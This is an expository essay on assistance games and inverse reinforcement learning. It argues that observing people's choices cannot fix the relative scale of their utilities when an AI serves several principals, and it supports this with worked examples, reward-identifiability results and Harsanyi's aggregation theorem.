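# Why people's behavior cannot fix the relative scale of their utilities for an AI that serves several of them

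## How an assistant learns what several people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine, called the assistant, that acts for a person without knowing at the outset what the person wants. The assistant has to learn this, mostly by watching what the person does. Researchers in artificial intelligence built the model for one assistant and one person, and later extended it to an assistant that acts for several people, called its principals. The extension raises an old problem from economics and philosophy, because the assistant needs a common unit to weigh one principal's gain against another's loss, and it is doubtful that anyone's behavior can supply one. The model is based on reinforcement learning, which concerns acting over time for the sake of reward, and utility theory, which concerns how far choices reveal the strength of a preference.

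### Decisions over time

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1, and a probability for each starting state. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. Because chance affects the return, an optimal policy is defined as one with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the ways events might go.

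A small example from the same work has a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The only reward is 1, for entering the last cell, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to walk right. Its expected return V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. From the first cell, the expected return is about 0.86.

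### From behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that observed behavior serves, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their two motives, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for building a capable artificial agent. An engineer could instead train a machine to copy the behavior directly, but a reward function often describes that behavior much more compactly.

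The problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions lead to the same behavior. Someone who always walks right in the corridor may be seeking a reward of 1 in the last cell, or a reward of 100. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell chose among these functions with an extra rule, which favors a reward function under which the observed policy beats every alternative by a margin. The rule gives the engineer one function to work with, but the others fit the observations equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the whole set of reward functions consistent with the data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, given the model's assumptions, and a reward function is usually only partly identifiable.

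### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a helpful machine must do more than infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, but it should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Second, inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who acts efficiently, as if no robot were there, but a person who knows that a robot is watching may do better to slow down and teach it.

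Their remedy is a game for two players, a human and an assistant. It begins with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the human's reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The robot does not know which meal the human wants, and each receives 1 if they make that meal and 0 otherwise.

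Another example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows why a human would teach the assistant. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But suppose the assistant starts with every θ equally likely and expects the human to make the most valuable pair. It would infer from two staples that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, which this human values at 45.9. If the human made one of each instead, the assistant would infer that the two items are equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on the first two items but gain 4.1 on the items the assistant makes.

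Because one number measures success for both players, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see can choose a plan for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of plans is then a planning problem for one agent that cannot observe θ. When principals disagree, no single number ranks the plans. Garrido-Merchán writes that with distinct rewards there is no best joint policy but "only equilibria", which are combinations of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

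For years researchers could solve only toy versions of the game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. A simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of a house by placing or removing blocks 200 times. With the assistant, the builder needed only 158 such actions, and the pair completed about 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over a long run, these algorithms earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share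 unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

All of this work concerns a single human, and the unit of reward in each model is a convention. The two weights in the office-supplies example add up to one, a correct block in Minecraft earns one point, and rewards in the repeated game lie between 0 and 1. With only one human to serve, a different convention would have worked just as well.

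### Several principals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned in passing that an assistant might one day maximize the collective utility of a group whose members have competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues developed this idea in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They point out that recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles and parole algorithms all affect many people, and that no system can match everyone's preferences when those preferences differ.

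Their formal model begins with a Markov decision process from which they remove the reward function. What remains is a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and a horizon T, the number of steps. Into this world they put N humans and one robot, the assistant. Each human h has a private reward function R_h, which the assistant does not know. A social welfare function W, a rule that turns everyone's rewards into one objective, combines them:

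R* = W(R_1, …, R_N).

The assistant's task is to maximize R*. Two common choices for W are the utilitarian sum of the rewards and the egalitarian minimum. The assistant cannot see any R_h, so each human supplies demonstrations, which are records of the states they passed through and the actions they took there. In the simplest procedure, the assistant applies inverse reinforcement learning to each person's demonstrations separately, combines the N inferred reward functions using W, and computes an optimal policy for the result. If the inference yields a probability distribution over reward functions, the assistant averages W over that distribution.

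The office supplies example shows how W works. Suppose Ann values a paperclip at 0.9 and a staple at 0.1, and Ben values them at 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that the assistant has inferred these values correctly and that everything it makes benefits both people.

| The assistant makes | Ann | Ben | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 36 | 117 | 36 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
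| 90 staples | 9 | 54 | 63 | 9 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities makes 90 paperclips, and one that maximizes the minimum makes 50 of each. Both calculations compare Ann's points with Ben's. The sum treats a point of hers as equal to a point of his, and the minimum depends on who has fewer points. But the size of a point comes from the convention that each person's two weights add up to one, and nothing Ann or Ben did shows that a point means the same to both.

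A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), uses W to combine each person's total reward over a whole course of events, whereas the first paper uses it to combine the reward functions themselves. The two methods give the same result for an undiscounted sum but can differ for the minimum. If two people take turns being well off, the smaller reward at each moment may always be zero even though both totals are high. Totals are more natural to compare when the question is how well each person fares in the end.

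Adding up people's utilities is still a common way to combine them. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which studies an AI agent acting for principals who discount the future at different rates, defines social welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. The paper also notes that a plain sum can express any system of weights, since one can multiply a person's rewards by the desired weight before adding. For the same reason, choosing the unit for a person's rewards also sets that person's weight.

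When an assistant serves several principals, they also have a reason to mislead it. Each wants a high reward for themselves, while the assistant pursues W, so a person may exaggerate a preference to pull the result their way. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard here. If people care little about the demonstrations they give, any deterministic procedure must let one person decide, allow only two outcomes, or sometimes make someone's best strategy depend on what the others do. Strategic behavior is a serious obstacle for such an assistant, but the problem with units is separate and would remain even if everyone acted honestly.

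### What the numbers of utility mean

A utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. In a sequential task, the utility of a course of events is the total reward it brings. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of what such numbers can mean, which relies on choices between lotteries.

A plain ranking reveals little about strength of preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit this ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 100. An observer can learn more by offering the traveler a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds until the traveler is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is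 3/4. Setting Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1 then gives Bangkok a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Setting them at 1 and 5 instead gives Bangkok a utility of 4. Each utility in the second set is four times the corresponding one in the first, plus one, and both sets describe the same choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works whenever a person's preferences meet four conditions:

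- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse their order.

If and only if the conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where the scale a is positive and the offset b is a constant. People sometimes violate Independence. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.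 No such utility function fits both preferences. The theorem therefore describes a favorable case, in which a utility function can represent the person's choices.

It also applies to sequential tasks because a policy is a kind of lottery. Walking right in the corridor gives some chance of reaching the last cell soon and some chance of reaching it late, and the expected return is the expected utility of that lottery.

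Temperature scales have the same structure as utility scales, as Wolfgang Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and different zero points. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so it is meaningless to call a 20-degree day twice as warm as a 10-degree day. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales, so the step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 in Fahrenheit too. Anyone can match two thermometers with unfamiliar markings by putting both in ice water and then in boiling water, but choices between lotteries provide no such shared fixed points for two people.

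Suppose two travelers both assign utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, and they have one ticket to Bangkok and one to Cardiff to share. Their total utility is 1.75 whoever gets which ticket. The first traveler's preferences can equally be represented by the utilities 1, 4 and 5. The total is then 5.75 if that traveler gets Cardiff and 5 if the other does, though neither traveler's preferences have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have identical preferences even if one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Judging which traveler gains more from Cardiff is an interpersonal comparison, which requires a further assumption.

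An assistant that adds up several people's utilities needs them in a common unit. Each person's choices, however many the assistant observes, determine that person's utilities only up to a scale and an offset. The choices therefore do not determine the relative scale λ, the factor that multiplies one person's utilities before the assistant adds them to another's. The value of λ can affect what the assistant does.

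## Why one person's scale and offset can be left open

An assistant that serves one person can usually do without the scale and offset of that person's reward function. Suppose that R fits the person's behavior, and replace it with a·R + b, where a is positive. The reward R_t at step t becomes a·R_t + b, so the return becomes

Σ γ^t (a·R_t + b) = a · Σ γ^t R_t + b · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = a · Σ γ^t R_t + b/(1 − γ).

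This equation holds for every possible course of events, so it also holds for the average over them. A policy with expected return V now has expected return a·V + b/(1 − γ). The factor a and the constant b/(1 − γ) are the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same. The factor a has to be positive because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative factor would reverse their order.

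In the three-cell corridor, always walking right from the first cell has an expected return of about 0.86, and always staying put has a return of 0. If we multiply every reward by 100 and add 5 at each step, the returns become about 136 and 50, so walking right still has the higher return. The argument also works for a task that always lasts T steps, because the constant then adds the same amount, b · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), to every policy's return.

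### Tasks that can end early

The proof requires the person to receive b equally often under every policy. But in many tasks, the person's actions determine when the task ends. If it ends after N steps, b contributes b · (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), which depends on N, so a positive b rewards the person for prolonging the task and a negative b rewards them for ending it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which each step brings a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, has a simpler case. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which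 ends the episode. If every step brings a reward of 1, the agent should keep alternating, and if every step brings −1, it should move to the third state at once.

In the corridor, even a small constant can change the walker's best behavior. Suppose that the walk ends in the last cell, and add b to the reward for each step. Entering the last cell brings 1 + b and then nothing more, while staying out of it forever brings b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b. If b is greater than 1/9, the walker does better by never entering the last cell.

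This exception does not conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In a·u + b, the constant is added once to the utility of each whole outcome, however long it takes. A constant added at every step favors longer outcomes, so it changes the preferences. Knox and colleagues point out that the data cannot reveal this constant if people compare stretches of behavior of equal length by their total reward, because it raises both totals equally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat a finished task as continuing forever in a final state where every step brings 0 reward. This sets a zero point for the other rewards.

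### Potential shaping

Behavior also leaves open a less obvious change to the reward function. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential can be any function of the state that is zero in states where the task ends. Over a course of events, the extra terms add up to

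−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount.

Suppose the potential is 0.5 in the middle cell of the corridor and 0 in the other two, and the walk ends in the last cell. Stepping from the first cell to the middle now brings 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the final step brings 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A walker who takes both steps without slipping still receives 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before, although the new rewards look like those of a walker who enjoys reaching the middle. Going back and forth gains the walker nothing, because stepping to the middle and back brings 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that no policy can raise its return by looping, even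 though single steps around a loop may bring extra reward. It also restates the converse from 1999, that if the extra reward depends only on the step taken and must preserve the best policies in every environment, it must have the potential form, apart from a change of scale and offset.

If the task never ends, an offset b is a kind of shaping, because setting the potential Φ to −b/(1 − γ) in every state gives γΦ − Φ = b. If the task can end, the potential must be zero in the final state, so this constant potential is not allowed. This is again the exception for tasks of variable length.

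### What different kinds of behavior reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* identifies exactly which changes to the reward function would be undetectable even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data. Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events are among the most informative data a perfectly rational person can provide, but they still leave open the scale of the reward function, any shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states, and the rewards for steps that can never happen.

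Watching someone act optimally reveals much less. Suppose a commuter always takes the train when a bus and a taxi are also available. We can infer that the train is the best option, but not whether the bus is better than the taxi, or whether either would be a slight inconvenience or a disaster. We can construct a reward function that fits the person's behavior by choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state, giving the actions the person takes just enough expected reward to produce those values, and giving every other action too little to reach them. Formally, the expected value of R′(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′) must be at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is a best action. The train is the best choice today under all of these reward functions, but if the trains stop running, the bus is best under some and the taxi under others.

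Chance creates another ambiguity if the reward depends on where a step leads. A step right from the middle of the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns a reward of 1 if it does, so its expected reward is 0.8. A reward of −1 for arriving and 8 for slipping has the same expected value, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. Both reward functions explain why the walker keeps trying to go right. But if someone repairs the floor so that every step succeeds, walking right is still best under the first function, while staying away is best under the second. The same work proves that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the old behavior can assign any expected reward at all.

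The ambiguities therefore differ in how much harm they can do. Changing the scale, or adding shaping that depends on the actual next state, preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor. An assistant that only needs a best policy can ignore both, though shaping can affect a normalization computed from the rewards. Not knowing how the person ranks actions they never take, or how reward is divided among chance outcomes, is harmless only while the environment stays the same.

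New environments can also help an observer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who chooses noisily, with a known choice precision β, and whose reward depends only on the state and the action. If there are n states and m actions, the reward function consists of n·m numbers. The policy supplies only n·(m − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, and they can serve as the values v(s) of the states. For any choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

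R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (the expected value of v(s′)).

The last two terms resemble shaping, but they use an average over next states in the environment that the observer watched. In another environment the average differs, so the terms no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can therefore determine the reward function up to a constant. The scale is fixed here only because the observer knows β in advance. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which does not assume this kind of noise and leaves both a scale and a constant open even when the environments are suitably chosen.

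*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out a simple solution, which is to set every v(s) to zero. If β is 1, the reward for each action is then the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits the observed behavior perfectly, but it predicts the same habits in every environment. For example, it predicts that someone who avoids a bridge because it is broken will still avoid it after it is repaired.

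Economists reached a similar conclusion about noisy choices before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimation method cannot remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis beyond finite lists of states and actions. Other papers add assumptions to narrow the set of candidate reward functions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, favors those with a sparse or otherwise simple structure. Such an assumption helps if it is true of the person, but behavior alone does not show that it is.

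### People who do not act rationally

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Real people are harder to model, partly because many discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that watching people who discount in such ways generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify the optimal policy.

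*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers an observer who assumes nothing about a person's rationality. It models the person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. A person who buys coffee every morning might want coffee, might want nothing and act out of routine, or might hate coffee and consistently choose what they want least.

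Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the stranger ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The explanation from pure routine is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behavior. And for any sensible explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives one that is about equally simple. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they want, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that any model of human behavior will be at least somewhat wrong in practice.

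The problem of scale is different because it remains even for a perfectly rational person who meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Mindermann and Armstrong call this ambiguity "unproblematic", since rescaling a reward function does not change the order of preference. This usual view is right for a single reward function, but an assistant that is still learning usually has several candidates.

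### An assistant that is still unsure

Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant for someone who loves either fish or steak, and it considers the two equally likely. Option p is a fish restaurant, q is a steakhouse, and r serves both but neither very well. If the person loves fish, the utilities of p, q and r are 1, 0 and 0.6. If the person loves steak, they are 0, k and 0.6k, where k is some positive number. The value of k does not affect what a steak lover would choose. For any k, a steak lover is indifferent between r and a gamble with a 60% chance of q and a 40% chance of p.

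The assistant picks the option with the highest average utility over the two hypotheses. The averages are 0.5 for p, 0.5k for q, and 0.3 + 0.3k for r.

| k | p | q | r | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | p |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | r |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | q |

Option p is best if k is below 2/3, r is best between 2/3 and 1.5, and q is best above 1.5. So the assistant's decision depends on k, even though there is only one person and that person's choices would be the same for every k.

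Stuart Armstrong states the general problem in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on comparing utility functions within one agent. An agent that assigns probability p to the utility function u and 1 − p to v would naturally maximize w = p·u + (1 − p)·v. Adding a constant c to u adds p·c to w, which doesn't change the decision. But multiplying u alone by a factor usually changes how w ranks the options.

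What remains true is that rescaling all the hypotheses by the same factor is harmless. If hypothesis i has probability P_i and utility function u_i, then

Σ P_i · (a·u_i + b_i) = a · Σ P_i·u_i + Σ P_i·b_i.

The last term is the same for every option, so each hypothesis can have its own offset b_i, as long as the offset applies to whole outcomes and not to each step. But all the hypotheses must share the same factor a.

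The assistance game does not leave the scale open, because its reward function assigns numbers for every possible θ on one scale. Whoever writes the function chooses that scale. In the office supplies example, the convention is that the weights of a paperclip and a staple, θ and 1 − θ, add up to one. Suppose the assistant considers θ = 1 and θ = 0.15 equally likely. It expects 90 paperclips to be worth (90 + 13.5)/2 = 51.75 and 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. An equally natural convention would give the more valuable item a weight of 1. This leaves the weights in the first hypothesis unchanged and divides those in the second by 0.85. The 90 paperclips are then worth about 52.9 and 50 of each item about 54.4, so the assistant makes 50 of each, even though both conventions describe the same two possible people. Measuring everything in hundredths would not affect the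 choice, because it rescales both hypotheses equally.

Armstrong's longer post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, shows how badly an arbitrary scale can distort a decision. In its example, someone who can create either one person or a thousand is unsure whether to maximize people's average utility or their total utility. The totals are so much larger than the averages that the total-utility theory tends to determine the choice even if it is very unlikely to be true. A third theory, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population, would outweigh both. Armstrong reports that he and the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill looked for a principled way to set the scales but found no method clearly better than the others in every respect.

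A commenter on the post suggested making a dollar worth the same under every theory. This is reasonable for hypotheses about one person's dinner, since money probably matters about as much to the person whether they love fish or steak. If the fish lover would pay $20 to get fish instead of steak, and the steak lover would pay $40 for the reverse, then k is 2. But this assumes that money matters equally in both cases. The commenter noted that the method could give strange answers for theories under which money has almost no value. Scaling a dollar up to the common value would give an enormous weight to everything else that matters under those theories.

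More evidence usually makes the problem smaller. In the restaurant example, multiplying the utilities under one hypothesis by k affects the decision in the same way as multiplying that hypothesis's odds by k. The fish restaurant is best when k·P₂/P₁ is below 2/3, where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the person loves fish and steak. If k is 1, fish has to be more than 1.5 times as likely as steak, and if k is 10, more than 15 times as likely. A few dinners could provide enough evidence in either case. But if two hypotheses predict the same behavior in every situation the assistant can observe, as the two explanations of the slippery corridor do, further observation won't change their odds, and the choice of k can still affect the decision.

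*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes comparing theories as formally analogous to comparing people. The sum p·u + (1 − p)·v has the same form whether u and v are two guesses about one person's utilities or the utilities of two people. But evidence can eliminate a wrong guess about one person. If Ann loves fish and Ben loves steak, both utility functions stay in the sum even after the assistant has learned everything their choices can reveal.

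## Why relative scale decides the outcome for several people

Suppose an assistant has to order one dish for Alice and Bob to share, from a menu of five meat-free dishes and five meat dishes. Alice wants a meat-free dish and doesn't mind which. Bob has a favorite meat dish, strongly dislikes another meat dish, and finds the other eight dishes equally acceptable. The assistant has watched both of them choose between dishes and between lotteries over dishes, and has learned their preferences perfectly. It records each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies Bob's by λ before adding them to Alice's.

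| Dish | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five meat-free dishes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5λ |
| Bob's favorite (meat) | 0 | 1 | λ |
| The dish Bob dislikes (meat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other three meat dishes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5λ |

A meat-free dish has the highest total if λ is below 2, and Bob's favorite does if λ is above 2. Switching from a meat-free dish to Bob's favorite lowers Alice's utility by 1 and raises Bob's by 0.5 on his own scale, so the switch raises the total only if 0.5λ is greater than 1.

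Alice's and Bob's choices don't depend on λ. Whatever its value, Bob orders his favorite when he eats alone, and he is indifferent between a meat-free dish and a coin toss between his favorite and the dish he dislikes, because 0.5λ = 0.5 × λ + 0.5 × 0. Two assistants that use different values of λ could therefore agree about every choice Alice and Bob would make and still order different dinners.

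The relative scale λ matters only when an option that is better for one person is worse for another. If the kitchen runs out of Bob's favorite, for example, a meat-free dish is best for every λ, because it is at least as good for Bob as anything left on the menu and better for Alice.

Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reports that Stuart Russell makes a similar distinction. In reply to the objection that humanity has no single set of values to put into a machine, Russell proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, in principle billions of them. A simple utilitarian AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would then reflect the plurality of human values. If an action affected only Chinese people or only Americans, the choice would reflect that group's values. An action that affected both groups would require tradeoffs, whether an AI system or the United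 Nations made the decision.

This answers the objection about a single set of values, but even perfect models of Alice and Bob don't determine how to trade off their preferences. As an example of limiting a person's weight, Russell says that someone's right to life outweighs another person's religious belief that requires killing them. That limit is a moral judgment about how much a preference should count, and it doesn't follow from the believer's choices.

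### Why more observation does not help

The dinner example illustrates a general argument with two premises:

1. Each person's behavior depends only on that person's own preferences and on the situation.
2. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number leaves that person's preferences unchanged.

It follows that the scales make no difference to how likely any behavior is. If u_A and u_B are Alice's and Bob's utility functions, then

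P(data | a·u_A, b·u_B) = P(data | u_A, u_B) for all positive a and b.

Suppose the assistant starts out thinking that λ = 1 and λ = 4 are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the initial odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. That ratio is always 1, even if the data include every choice that either person would make in any environment. The two values remain equally likely however long the assistant watches, which means the relative scale is not identifiable.

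The assistant's estimate of λ can still change if its initial beliefs connect scale with preferences. If it assumes that people with an unusual favorite care more about food, learning that Bob has an unusual favorite will raise its estimate. But the data show only what Bob likes. Whoever gave the assistant its initial beliefs supplied the connection between his tastes and how much they matter.

Averaging over the possible values of λ doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. In Alice's units, the expected total is 2.25 for a meat-free dish and 2.5 for Bob's favorite, so the assistant orders Bob's favorite. An assistant that used Bob's units would instead multiply Alice's utilities by 1/λ, which is either 1 or 1/4. The expected totals would be 1.125 for a meat-free dish and 1 for Bob's favorite, so it would order a meat-free dish. As with the single diner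 who might love fish or steak, the average depends on how the assistant matches the units across its hypotheses.

Finding λ therefore requires rejecting a premise or adding another. If people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, their behavior depends on the size of a utility difference as well as on which option they prefer, contrary to the first premise. Proposals to measure how fast people choose, or to ask how strongly they feel, also contradict the first premise. Using the sacrifices people make for each other means dropping the word "own", because a person who gives something up for someone else may be comparing the other person's gain with their own loss.

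Using money as the common unit is compatible with both premises but adds a third, that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Normalization adds a rule that sets each person's scale from the shape of their utility function. A designer could also accept the argument and use a decision rule that doesn't add utilities in an arbitrary common unit. Someone could reject the second premise by counting strength of desire as part of a preference. But the assistant would then need behavior that reveals this strength, which again raises the question of whether behavior depends on anything besides the ranking of options.

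Strategic behavior violates the first premise too, because how much Bob exaggerates may depend on what he expects Alice to do. But strategic behavior doesn't reveal λ, since multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which strategy is best for him. The argument therefore works with a weaker premise, that behavior depends only on everyone's preferences and on what they expect of one another and of the assistant. Fickinger and colleagues show in their second paper that people have no reason to mislead an assistant if they obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Their behavior is then honest evidence of what each person prefers, but it is equally compatible with every λ.

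### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. His theorem concerns a group of people and a social observer, who ranks lotteries on behalf of the group. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with three assumptions:

- Expected utility: each person's preferences, and the observer's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
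- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the observer. If someone also strictly prefers it, the observer strictly prefers it too.
- Independent prospects: for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference but everyone else is indifferent.

The dinner example meets the last condition. Only Bob cares about the difference between his favorite dish and the one he dislikes, and only Alice cares about the difference between a meat-free dish and an ordinary meat dish.

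Choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions u_1, …, u_n for the people and u_0 for the observer. The theorem then states that there are unique positive weights w_i and a unique constant c such that

u_0 = w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n + c.

In the two-person case, if two lotteries both give Alice expected utility x and Bob expected utility y, neither person has a preference between them, so the observer doesn't either. The observer's utility is therefore a function F(x, y). A coin toss between two lotteries gives Alice the average of her two expected utilities, and likewise for Bob and the observer. So the value of F halfway between two points is the average of its values at those points, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. F is therefore a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant, and the Strong Pareto condition makes the weights positive.

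The weights depend on the units. If we multiply u_B by k, we must divide w_B by k to describe the same observer. For example, an observer who is indifferent between a meat-free dish and Bob's favorite gives Bob twice Alice's weight under the utilities in the table. If we instead record Bob's utilities on a scale from 0 to 2, the same observer gives Alice and Bob equal weights, and on a scale from 0 to 200, Bob's weight is a hundredth of Alice's. Karni and Weymark point out that either the utilities must be in the same units or the weights must convert between different units, as exchange rates do for currencies.

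An instruction to give everyone equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of their utilities. If both people's utilities run from 0 to 1, equal weights favor a meat-free dish. If Bob's run from 0 to 4 instead, equal weights favor the dish he likes most, by a total of 4 to 3. Harsanyi's assumptions allow every positive λ, so an assistant can satisfy all of them and still have no basis for choosing a particular λ.

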